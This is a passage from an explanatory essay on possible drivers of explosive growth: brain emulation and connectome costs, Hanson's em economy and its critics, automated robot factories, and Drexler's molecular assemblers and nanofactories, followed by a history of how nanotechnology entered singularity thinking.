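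In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system that Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners made. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts the total at about 166,700 neurons.

Costs have also fallen, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the original roundworm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for checking a whole mouse connectome by hand, in a project lasting up to 17 years. Its author now thinks a mouse would take about five years and $100 million, thanks to methods that enlarge the tissue, colour-code its neurons and let AI correct the tracing. Scaled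 up by the number of neurons, this comes to about $120 billion for a human brain. Governments could afford that, but nobody has yet shown that the methods work on a whole mouse.

Even a perfect map of a brain's connections would leave a lot of guesswork. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article on whether a connectome is enough to run a brain, explains how researchers built a well-known fly model in 2024. The wiring and the number of contacts between neurons came from the map, and a program predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits. The researchers gave every neuron the same electrical properties, since nobody can measure them all. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When they activated the same cells in live flies, some of the model's predictions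 held up and others failed.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a brain model based on this earlier work to a virtual body, and now plans to emulate a mouse within two years. The virtual fly walks, grooms and feeds, but lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a brain. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes an experiment in which researchers attached a roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so most of the skill must have come from the training.

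### What copying and speed would add

Copying a working emulation is easier than building the first one. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can have another skilled adult, with the same memories and habits, in roughly the time the file takes to load. Copying also reduces training costs, since one emulation can learn a job and a million copies can then do it.

Speed is a separate advantage, and existing simulations are far from providing it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its builders inferred the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, so it wasn't an emulation of any particular person. Even this crude model would need to be about a hundred million times faster to run at a million times human speed.

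Suppose engineers manage it anyway. A subjective year then passes in about 31 seconds, and the mind has to wait a very long time for everything outside:

| Event | Outside time | Subjective wait |
|---|---|---|
| A person says one sentence | 5 seconds | 58 days |
| A light signal goes to the far side of the Earth and back | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
| An experiment runs overnight | 8 hours | About 900 years |
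| A factory makes a new chip | 3 months | 250,000 years |

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that every physical process has its own timescale, and that a mind looking for faster hardware has to test its ideas on real materials. It could simulate some of the experiments, but if the answer depends on unfamiliar physics, the simulation has to work at a finer level than the process itself and usually runs slower than real time. So the fast mind would be very good at mathematics, programming and planning, but not much better than anyone else at finding out how a new material behaves.

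A mind running this fast might also wear out. Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects emulated minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, and at this speed three centuries take about two and a half hours. The owner could restart the mind from an earlier copy, but it would lose everything it had worked out since. A very long project would therefore need each mind to teach its successor, as human generations do.

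### Hanson's economy of copies

*The Age of Em* is the most detailed scenario of this kind. Hanson calls the emulations "ems" and assumes that they are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them beyond limited tweaks. He then applies standard economics and other social science to work out how the ems would live.

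Copying pushes wages down. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work is worth $10, somebody can profit by making another copy. More copies compete for the same jobs, and pay falls until there is little profit left. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of a thousand different people compete for work. In his scenario, copies of the thousand most productive people get most of the jobs, and most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working, but they own much of the capital and can live comfortably on the returns.

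In Hanson's scenario, the world economy doubles every few weeks. Ems typically run about a thousand times faster than people, but he doesn't think this adds much to growth. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so one em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed, and does about as much work. Growth rises mainly because, as in his model of machine intelligence, factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. The economy can then double in about the time that factories need to produce their own mass in new equipment. He gets a similar figure by extrapolating from the earlier jumps in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

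### Objections to the em economy

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, wrote in a hostile review for Econlib (2016) that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate. Hanson had cited a 3D printer that could make half of its own parts in three days, and calculated that it could copy itself within five weeks even if the other half took ten times as long. Caplan replied that real economies have hundreds of other bottlenecks, including zoning rules, natural resources and any crucial task that ems turn out to be bad at. He thought the printer argument was still stronger than Hanson's extrapolation from past eras, which Hanson himself had called a weak clue.

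The bottleneck objection seems right about the growth rate. If some essential input takes a year to double, the economy can't keep doubling every month unless producers learn to use less of it. On wages, Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that adding workers without adding enough of everything else makes each extra worker less productive, and that some things, such as railways, are much harder to expand than computing power. So slow-growing capital would hold back Hanson's boom but make his prediction of low wages more likely.

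Even without such delays, monthly doubling couldn't last long. Output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year and 17-million-fold in two. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly ten thousand times as much power as people now use, so if energy use grew in step with output, about thirteen doublings would exhaust it. Hanson expects very efficient hardware, which would delay that limit, and he expects the whole era to last only a year or two.

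Caplan also argued that employers would choose the most docile and hard-working people to copy, so Hanson can't assume that ems would behave like humans in general. Hanson predicts that ems would be unusually productive workaholics, but the objection still seems a serious problem for his more detailed predictions, such as those about their politics and love lives. It hardly weakens his argument about growth, since a docile workforce would presumably grow just as fast.

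A third objection is that ems might seize humans' property. Hanson hopes they would leave it alone, because both groups would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing everything, the risk would reach about 40 per cent after a hundred generations. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks the ems would be docile. But the calculation is a good argument against relying on an institution just because it has survived for a few human lifetimes.

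Hanson's weakest assumption now looks to be that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived, leaving plenty of work for ems. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, and AI models already help to write the code for their successors.

### Which loop could still compete

Emulation is the only one of these routes that removes the slow human step from the loop. Emulated researchers could develop cheaper hardware and more efficient emulation software, which would make it possible to run more emulated researchers. This is the same labour explosion as in Ord's model, and it accelerates under the same condition, that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. But an emulation has to remain faithful to a brain, so its software may reach a limit sooner than that of an AI that engineers can freely redesign.

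The loop would also produce more and faster minds, but not necessarily better ones. One of Caplan's readers expected people to redesign the minds too, by removing self-awareness and keeping the intellect. Hanson answered that we don't know of a part of the brain for self-awareness that someone could remove while leaving the rest working. The reader agreed, but replied that anyone who could emulate brains would understand them far better than we do now, and would have an unlimited number to experiment on. This reply has some merit, because fast copies could test many small improvements even if nobody found a part to remove. If that worked, emulation could lead to an intelligence explosion too.

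The main difficulty for brain emulation is arriving before advanced AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and Asimov Press expects the first human emulation in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. The field also relies on AI to trace neurons, so faster progress in AI would probably bring emulation closer without putting it ahead of AI. Emulation could still come first if AI stalled below human level, or if governments stopped AI development but let neuroscience continue. Otherwise, advanced AI will probably help build the first human emulation.

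## Self-replicating production, from robot factories to molecular assemblers

A production system that makes everything it needs, including its own workers, can grow very fast without anyone in it becoming more intelligent. Suppose a machine takes a time T to build a complete copy of itself. After one such period there are two machines, after two periods there are four, and so on. Starting from N₀ machines, the number at time t is

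N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

This is exponential growth with a doubling time of T. The same equation covers bacteria, robot factories and machines that build with single atoms. The scenarios differ mainly in T, which ranges from about two years to about 15 minutes. T also depends on how much of their time the machines spend copying themselves. A machine shop that could copy itself in a year will need about two years if it spends half its time on work for customers.

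The growth lasts only while everything the machines need doubles along with them. Materials or energy can run short, and waste heat is a less obvious limit. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power, almost all of which ends up as heat. Six doublings would bring that heat to about 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. Solar power would add much less, since most of the sunlight would have turned into heat anyway.

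Design limits production in a different way. Machines can keep copying an existing design without new ideas, but they can't make a product that nobody has designed.

### Growth modes in economic history

The growth modes Hanson found in economic history (hunting, farming and industry) offer some precedent for a sudden fall in doubling times. There are no direct figures for world output before the last two centuries or so, but most people lived close to subsistence, so population gives a rough idea of output. The economic historian Brad DeLong used this to estimate output back to a million years BC. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced DeLong's oldest population figures with newer ones and fitted curves to the resulting 54 data points.

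His three exponentials matched the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson didn't simply add the exponentials together. If x is the output of an older mode and y that of a newer one, he combined them as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a controls how abruptly the newer mode takes over. The best fit for the arrival of farming was a = 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a very gradual one, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other.

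In this view, a new growth mode begins as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Most fast-growing industries slow down once they depend on customers and suppliers who grow more slowly. Very occasionally, one changes the rest of the economy so much that all of it starts to grow at the new rate.

Doubling times fell by a factor of about 250 with farming and about 140 with industry. Hanson also counts an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which adds another drop by a factor of about 150. If the next drop is by any of these factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

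The timing fits less well. Hunting and farming each lasted for between seven and nine doublings of output. If industry had done the same, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson said that the transition seemed overdue, or would come around 2075 if industry lasted for as many doublings as brain growth did. He also expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster, cutting the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months. His range fits better with the earlier model's doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never grown that fast. The model accounts for the gap by treating industrialisation as unfinished.

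Two or three jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the older data are poor. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who had written a technical paper on the subject, doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than informal argument when the data are this poor. The extrapolation may still be a good reason not to dismiss a doubling time of weeks out of hand.

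Hanson favours the machine workers of his other models as the cause of the next jump. He points out that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and that human time is the one thing the economy is always short of.

### Factories that build factories

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses government statistics on American industry to estimate how fast that growth would be. He assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and says current systems are not close to this. He thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that the robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would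 pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder's method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings it holds. In simplified form, let x be the list of outputs, A the inputs that industries use up for each unit of output, and B the equipment they need for each unit of output. If the economy consumes nothing and grows at a rate g, then

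x = Ax + gBx

The first term on the right covers supplies and replacements for worn-out parts, and the second covers new equipment. The solution gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. Robots and chips are two more kinds of equipment in the calculation.

The calculation is easy with a single product. Say a group of machines weighs 100 tonnes and makes 90 tonnes of parts a year, 20 of which replace worn-out parts. The other 70 tonnes can become new machines, so g is 0.7 a year and the doubling time is 0.69/0.7, or about one year. Binder used 2017 tables for 402 American industries and found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips made little difference.

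So existing methods of production could support much faster growth than today's. They don't because a new factory is no use without workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. If the owners of an automated economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder discusses why such an economy would also build cheap, disposable infrastructure. When capital can double every year, the work a machine will do in ten years is worth about a thousandth of the same work today. A machine that lasts five years is then worth about 97 per cent as much as one that lasts fifty, so buyers would pay little extra for durability.

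The build-up would be slower because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. This could raise output a great deal, but production can't yet replicate itself because nobody can manufacture more workers. The second phase is autonomous replicators, which correspond roughly to the robot factories in Binder's calculation. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, another name for molecular nanotechnology. The explosion doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because ordinary factories have already started to copy themselves by then.

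Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times of about a week, and they think the argument for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software. Binder's work suggests one reason, which is that an automated economy can grow by making more of what it already has, whereas software improves only if someone finds a better idea.

A reader of Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* proposed an extra stage between factories and nanotechnology, in which engineers might breed huge numbers of fly-like creatures and merge them, through something like metamorphosis, into large biological robots that build ordinary factories. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. That doubling time is more than a hundred times shorter than Binder's, but the merging is pure speculation.

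### Bottlenecks

Caplan used bottlenecks as an objection to the em economy, but Hanson had already made a more general version of the argument. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that an enormous improvement in one input raises output only a little, because the other inputs limit how much can be produced. He thought that even free electricity generation would have had a minor effect at first, since most of what consumers paid was for transporting the power.

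Hanson also argued that the economy's growth rate depends on the worst project that still gets funded, because investors take the best projects first and compete for them until the extra profit is gone. A technology that makes a few industries extremely productive may do nothing for that project. To cause explosive growth, a technology has to improve almost every kind of capital, and Hanson challenged enthusiasts to explain in standard economic terms why theirs would.

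Binder's calculation partly meets this challenge, because every industry uses labour. But it describes an automated economy that already has the right mix of machines, and the bottlenecks may matter more while the economy is still building that mix.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, examines the practical obstacles. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from almost nothing. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The entire world supply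 would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

The Second World War shows how much a determined government can speed up production. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilisation and by a factor of 2.8 a year afterwards, which is a doubling every eight months. This is faster than Binder's estimate, but aircraft makers could take workers and machines from other industries, which a whole economy cannot do.

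Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if the makers of reducers expanded aggressively. These figures mostly leave out the contribution of robots that help build other robots. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AGI, so the two estimates are not wildly different.

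Binder replies to the bottleneck argument that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so ores could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years. He accepts that regulation would cause delays but doubts that it could stop the process, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This last claim is a guess about politics, with much less evidence behind it than the tables have.

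His most interesting reply concerns tasks that machines can't do. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other tasks can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. He thinks engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. A 20-fold increase takes a little over four doublings, which gives the engineers more than four years if production doubles every year, but only about a month if it doubles every week. A bottleneck that hardly matters to a robot economy could therefore halt a much faster one.

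### Drexler's assembler

An ordinary factory is slow to copy because its machines are large and come from many specialised suppliers. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a far smaller replicator in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He complained that existing technology handles atoms "in unruly herds", a phrase he kept in the updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006). A machinist cuts away vast numbers of atoms at a time, and a chemist mixes molecules and waits for them to collide. Drexler wanted machines that would place each atom or small group of atoms where a design requires.

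The process starts with feedstock, a supply of simple molecules. Conveyors carry them to the machine, where some provide energy and others become part of the product. Each building molecule must arrive in a known position and orientation, because the next steps depend on it.

Positional control comes from a stiff mechanical arm with a molecular tool at its tip. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one of Drexler's designs for such an arm. It is 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, and has about 4 million atoms, not counting the base, controls or power supply.

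The arm then carries out mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a tool holds a molecule in position to make a chosen bond form. Molecules in solution can bump into each other anywhere, so a chemist has to find a reaction that happens only in the right place. In mechanosynthesis, the arm sets the place by positioning the molecule. Drexler did not claim that this method could build every possible structure. Some, for example, might be stable when complete but fall apart when half built.

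An assembler combines all of this in one machine. In the 1986 text, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, it looks like a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape, perhaps a long molecule with a pattern of bumps, and the pattern controls the arm's movements and tool changes. The whole assembler has about a million atoms.

Drexler estimated the speed of an assembler's arm by comparing it with enzymes and human arms. A fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second. The assembler's arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, so it should be able to move back and forth about 50 million times as often. A million movements per second would therefore be slow for it, like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

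Even so, one arm would be too slow to make anything large. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and an arm that placed a million of them per second would take 1.6 trillion years. Finishing in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms working at once. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so in Drexler's scheme the assemblers build more assemblers. Chemists and physicists have disputed whether any such machine could work, but if one did, its growth would be easy to calculate.

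### A thousand seconds per copy

An assembler needs more equipment before it can copy itself. Drexler's replicator has several arms, a tape reader, machinery to process chemicals, and a small computer, which accounts for 100 million atoms. He put the total at less than 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion, to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms per second, the copying time is

T = 10⁹ / 10⁶ = 1,000 seconds

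This is about 17 minutes, roughly what a bacterium takes under good conditions.

Drexler then imagined one replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals and copying itself every 1,000 seconds. Because the copies also make copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. If only the original did any copying, it would make 36 copies in that time.

If a replicator is mostly carbon, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so all 69 billion together would be a hard-to-see speck of about 1.4 milligrams. Drexler wrote correctly that they would weigh a ton in less than a day. Reaching a ton takes about 29 more doublings after the first 36, for a total of about 18 hours.

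| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 36 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Automated economy with existing methods | 1 year | 36 years |
| World economy, if the pattern of growth modes repeats | About 2 weeks | 1.4 years |
| Fruit flies, by mass | 1 to 3 days | 5 weeks to 3½ months |
| Molecular replicator | 1,000 seconds | 10 hours |

The comparison understates the importance of factories. A replicator starts from almost nothing, whereas world industry already has billions of tons of equipment, so three or four doublings would transform it. Industry could never get near 36 doublings, because even a single car factory that doubled 36 times would become more than eight factories for every person alive.

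Slow copying would also make most self-copying factories commercially unviable. A millionfold expansion requires 20 doublings, which Freitas and Merkle estimate would take a self-copying machine shop between 2 and 20 years. Its owners would have to pay skilled operators all that time without selling anything, and the factory would be outdated by the end. For molecular replicators, Freitas and Merkle estimate about two and a half days. At 1,000 seconds per copy, 20 doublings would actually take five and a half hours, but either time is short enough to remove the problem.

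### What the example leaves out

Drexler's margin was generous in one respect. A replicator of 150 million atoms would take only 150 seconds to copy, even with one arm doing all the work. Most of the omissions, however, would slow the process down or stop it:

- The replicators need specially prepared molecules. A kilogram of feedstock would last for about 55 doublings, or a little over 15 hours. When the replicators weigh a ton, they need another ton of feedstock within the next 1,000 seconds. In the version that Freitas and Merkle describe, each machine does its building in a sealed space inside itself, and growth stops when the special chemicals run out. Popular accounts sometimes dropped this condition. The computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) had the replicators making copies out of air or mud.
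- Building releases heat. Suppose that each atom costs one electron-volt, less than a third of the energy of a typical bond between carbon atoms. A ton of replicators would then give off 8 megawatts while copying, enough to boil away about three tons of water in every cycle.
- Mistakes add up. Each copy needs a billion correct placements. If each placement has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the machine, only 37 per cent of the copies work. Ten hours would then produce about 79,000 working replicators instead of 69 billion.
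- A replicator has to make every one of its parts. If a single component must come from outside, the population can grow only as fast as the supply of that component.
- Ten hours of copying produces a lot of replicators and nothing else. Somebody still has to design a useful product, write the instructions for it, and work out how billions of tiny machines can cooperate on one object.

Slower copying would not necessarily matter. Even if the complications together made each cycle a hundred times longer, the replicators would still double in a little over a day, about as fast as fruit flies. The harder problems are those that stop growth altogether, such as a missing component or an exhausted supply of feedstock.

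### The desktop factory

Drexler himself had given up the free-floating replicator by 1992, when he published the technical book *Nanosystems*. He had decided that tiny machines that copy themselves were unnecessary, and he later called the earlier approach "needlessly complex and inefficient". A free-floating replicator has to carry its own computer, instructions and chemical plant, most of which does nothing for the final product. In a factory, many simple machines can share controls, power and feedstock, and each can repeat one job.

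The factory in the 1992 design takes in small organic molecules, sorts them and orients them. Fixed machines then join them into small blocks, and larger machines join these into bigger blocks. Freitas and Merkle call this convergent assembly. If every piece consists of a thousand smaller pieces, ten levels of assembly are enough to build a car from molecules, since 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰, more than the number of atoms in a car. The factory would make about a kilogram of product an hour.

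Drexler gave similar figures in 2006. A 10-kilogram factory would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, and raw materials would be the main cost. At a dollar per kilogram, sheets that turn sunlight into electricity would cost about one cent per square metre.

The new design has no microscopic replicators, but production could still grow exponentially. As the Foresight Institute, an organisation that Drexler co-founded, points out, a nanofactory could make another nanofactory, so the stock of capital could double in days or less. Unlike a microscopic replicator, each new factory would need people or robots to order it, install it, and connect it to power and feedstock. A manufacturer could also sell factories whose software prevented them from making more factories.

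If each 10-kilogram factory copied itself once a day, there would be about a billion factories after 30 days, weighing about 11 million tonnes in total. At one electron-volt per atom, running them would take about a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's current electricity supply, and two days later they would need all of it. Growth would then have to wait for new power stations, unless the factories made their own power supply. Drexler's solar sheet could greatly ease this constraint, because 10 kilograms of it covers hundreds of square metres. At an ordinary 20 per cent efficiency, the sheet one factory made in a day could power about a dozen factories, so fewer than a tenth of them would have to make it. A billion factories would need about 25,000 square kilometres of sheet, roughly the area of Sicily. Growth would then be limited by how fast anyone could find the land and lay the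 sheets out.

### Would fast production be a singularity?

Copying at a fixed speed produces only exponential growth, so it never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense. The doubling time would have to keep shrinking, which requires someone to keep finding better designs. Production alone also does not meet Vinge's criterion, which requires greater-than-human minds.

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Bostrom singled out superintelligence and mature molecular manufacturing, with a nearly general assembler, as especially important technologies. He asked what would happen if people had one without the other.

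With assemblers but no superintelligence, he expected very fast technological progress by the standards of the time, but not a singularity. Designing complex machines or medical instruments atom by atom would take a huge amount of work, and it would probably be several years before people made most things this way.

Software is a good precedent for this argument, because copying a program costs almost nothing but good programs still take years to write. Fast manufacture would save some design time, since engineers could test a prototype within hours instead of weeks. Say a product takes three years to design and one year to put into production, and half of the design time is spent waiting for prototypes. Instant manufacture would cut the total from four years to a year and a half, and the remaining time would depend on how fast people think.

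Hanson reached a similar conclusion from economics. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing. That cost made up less than 10 per cent of the American economy, and if it disappeared, the country could afford about 11 per cent more of everything. This estimate may be too low, since a nanofactory could also make solar panels, computers and parts for buildings. But even if every cost except wages disappeared, prices would fall by only about a third. Binder's economy grows so much faster because it removes the need for human workers.

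The Foresight Institute thinks the design problem can be solved without superintelligence. It expects specialised engineering software, without the full range of human thought, to design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human teams. Nanofactories would make much better computers for this software, so each technology would speed up the other. If this is right, Bostrom's two cases leave out an important one in between, where design is automatic but nobody has built a mind that is better than ours in general. There could then be extremely fast growth in products similar to those engineers already understand, but much slower progress on anything that needs a new idea.

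Bostrom thought that superintelligence without assemblers might still be enough for a singularity. The lack of assemblers would rule out some of the most extreme possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if we count thought and experience among them. Binder's figures make this case stronger than it was in 1998, because once machine intelligence exists, robots and ordinary factories could double every year or two without assemblers.

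He also expected either technology to lead fairly soon to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a human brain. Programmers could then use neural networks or genetic algorithms to create intelligence, or they could upload outstanding human brains and run them at high speed. Given the hardware, he guessed that the programming might take as little as a few years. If the programming turned out to be very hard, uploads might become the first weak superintelligences, and if uploading failed too, the singularity would be delayed.

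The step from nanotechnology to superintelligence now looks less important, because AI developers have obtained enormous computing power from conventional chip factories. The step from superintelligence to nanotechnology matters more, but it is doubtful that it would happen quickly. A superintelligence would have plenty of designs, but it would have to wait for experiments, just as a sped-up emulation would, and the first assembler would have to be built without the help of other assemblers.

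## Why nanotechnology became a common answer

From 1986 until about 2008, molecular nanotechnology appeared in many accounts of the singularity. Writers used it to explain how the computers would be built, how brains would be copied, or what a superintelligence would do first. None of the basic mechanisms needs it. Vinge's four routes to greater-than-human intelligence don't include it, and a robot factory could copy itself with ordinary tools. The science writer Philip Ball gives part of the explanation in *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for the magazine Aeon. At the end of the twentieth century, nanotechnology was the technology people expected to bring utopia or disaster, while AI "didn't seem to be getting very far".

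### How readers received Engines of Creation

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* and called the book the best attempt so far to prepare people for what they might become. Drexler came from the movement for settling space. *Eric Drexler*, a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a paper on solar sails that he co-wrote for a 1979 conference on space manufacturing. The historian W. Patrick McCray (2012) places the promoters of space colonies, AI, life extension and nanotechnology in one tradition. They believed in rationality, systems and control, and they expected technology to bring desirable social change more or less by itself. Nanotechnology therefore had a ready audience, part of which already cared about machine intelligence and longer lives.

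Whole Earth Review's *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) criticized a "cult of Nanotechnology" that had grown out of a study group, with Drexler's book as its manifesto. Most scientists ignored the subject and, according to Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing*, regarded its more extravagant claims as science fiction. Science-fiction writers welcomed it. The novelist Kathleen Ann Goonan read Drexler in 1990 and drew on his ideas in her first book, and Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* lists nanotechnology with time machines and interstellar travel among the genre's core plot devices.

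People connected the singularity with nanotechnology mostly online. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall founded a nanotechnology newsgroup and moderated it for ten years. The Extropy Institute, which Max More co-founded to promote the technological improvement of human beings, ran a mailing list from 1991, and Hanson, Sandberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all wrote for it. Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity*, a page filed under "Extropianism", records some of the group's vocabulary. Sandberg defined the singularity there as a great acceleration "powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI, and perhaps uploading", listing nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky ranked ideas by how much future shock they cause. He put nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI on level three and the singularity on level four, so someone who had reached level four would be unlikely to dispute nanotechnology.

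### Known physics and living cells

Nanotechnology appeared to need no new science. Miller's *What happened to nanotechnology* cites the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 remark that physics does not forbid moving atoms one by one. Living cells seemed to confirm that nanotechnology was possible, because they are full of molecular machines that follow instructions and copy themselves. Researchers have since mapped one of these machines, the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail, in atomic detail (Chemistry World, *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail*).

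The existence of cells can't fully explain why people preferred nanotechnology to AI, because human brains show that matter can think, just as cells show that molecules can build. But Drexler could estimate the speed of an arm, the mass of a replicator and the time it would take to copy itself, years before anyone could build one. Nobody in 1986 could calculate how much computing an artificial scientist would need, or which program it would have to run.

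Cells are also weaker evidence for Drexler's assembler than his readers often assumed. The closest equivalent in a cell is the ribosome, which reads a strand of messenger RNA and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. In bacteria it adds about 20 per second, whereas Drexler's arm would place a million atoms or small groups of atoms per second. Each amino acid contains between 10 and 27 atoms, but the arm would still be thousands of times faster. A bacterium can copy itself in 20 minutes only because it has tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once, and they all make only protein, in water. Biology therefore shows that programmable molecular construction is possible, but Drexler needed physics to support the speed and wide choice of materials he proposed.

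In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler explained that *Engines of Creation* used a less conservative standard of proof and discussed a wider range of possibilities than *Nanosystems*. The later book argued only that certain manufacturing systems, with fewer input materials and fewer applications, were feasible in principle. Many singularity writers promised what *Engines of Creation* described but based their confidence on *Nanosystems*.

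Even a sound argument that physics permits a machine doesn't give a date for it. Physics also permits a city on Mars.

### One invention for several gaps

The other scenarios all had missing parts, and nanotechnology could apparently supply most of them.

The first was computing hardware. In 1998, Sandberg wrote that chip components seemed likely to reach the nanoscale around 2020, and many people expected molecular manufacturing to take over from there. He considered what would happen if it arrived ten years late. One possibility was that the industry would turn to huge numbers of parallel processors, and by 2030 would have moved so far in that direction that the new chips no longer fitted. This was a good guess, as AI developers now train their models on many thousands of parallel chips from conventional factories. More hardware would not have been enough anyway. Alexander Chislenko pointed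 out in the same discussion that a program that models an insect would, on a machine a million times more powerful, only model more insects and run them faster.

Whole brain emulation needed a way to scan the brain, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, to record a working brain from the inside during the 2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the brain has too little room for them to move around. The sizes involved support his objection for robots that leave the bloodstream. The gaps between brain cells are mostly tens of nanometres wide, while the arm of Drexler's assembler alone is 100 nanometres long. Capillaries are a hundred times wider than the gaps and run close to every neuron, so a robot could travel through them and record from nearby neurons, but it could not reach most of the connections between neurons from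 there.

Nanotechnology also had a more personal appeal because it promised to repair the body. Middle-aged readers would find a singularity in 2045 much more attractive if something would keep them alive until then. Drexler imagined robots that would attack viruses in the bloodstream and clear deposits from artery walls, and suggested that later machines might revive people whose bodies had been preserved in the cold. The New York Review of Books quotes Kurzweil as expecting nanobots to perform many roles in the body, "including reversing human aging".

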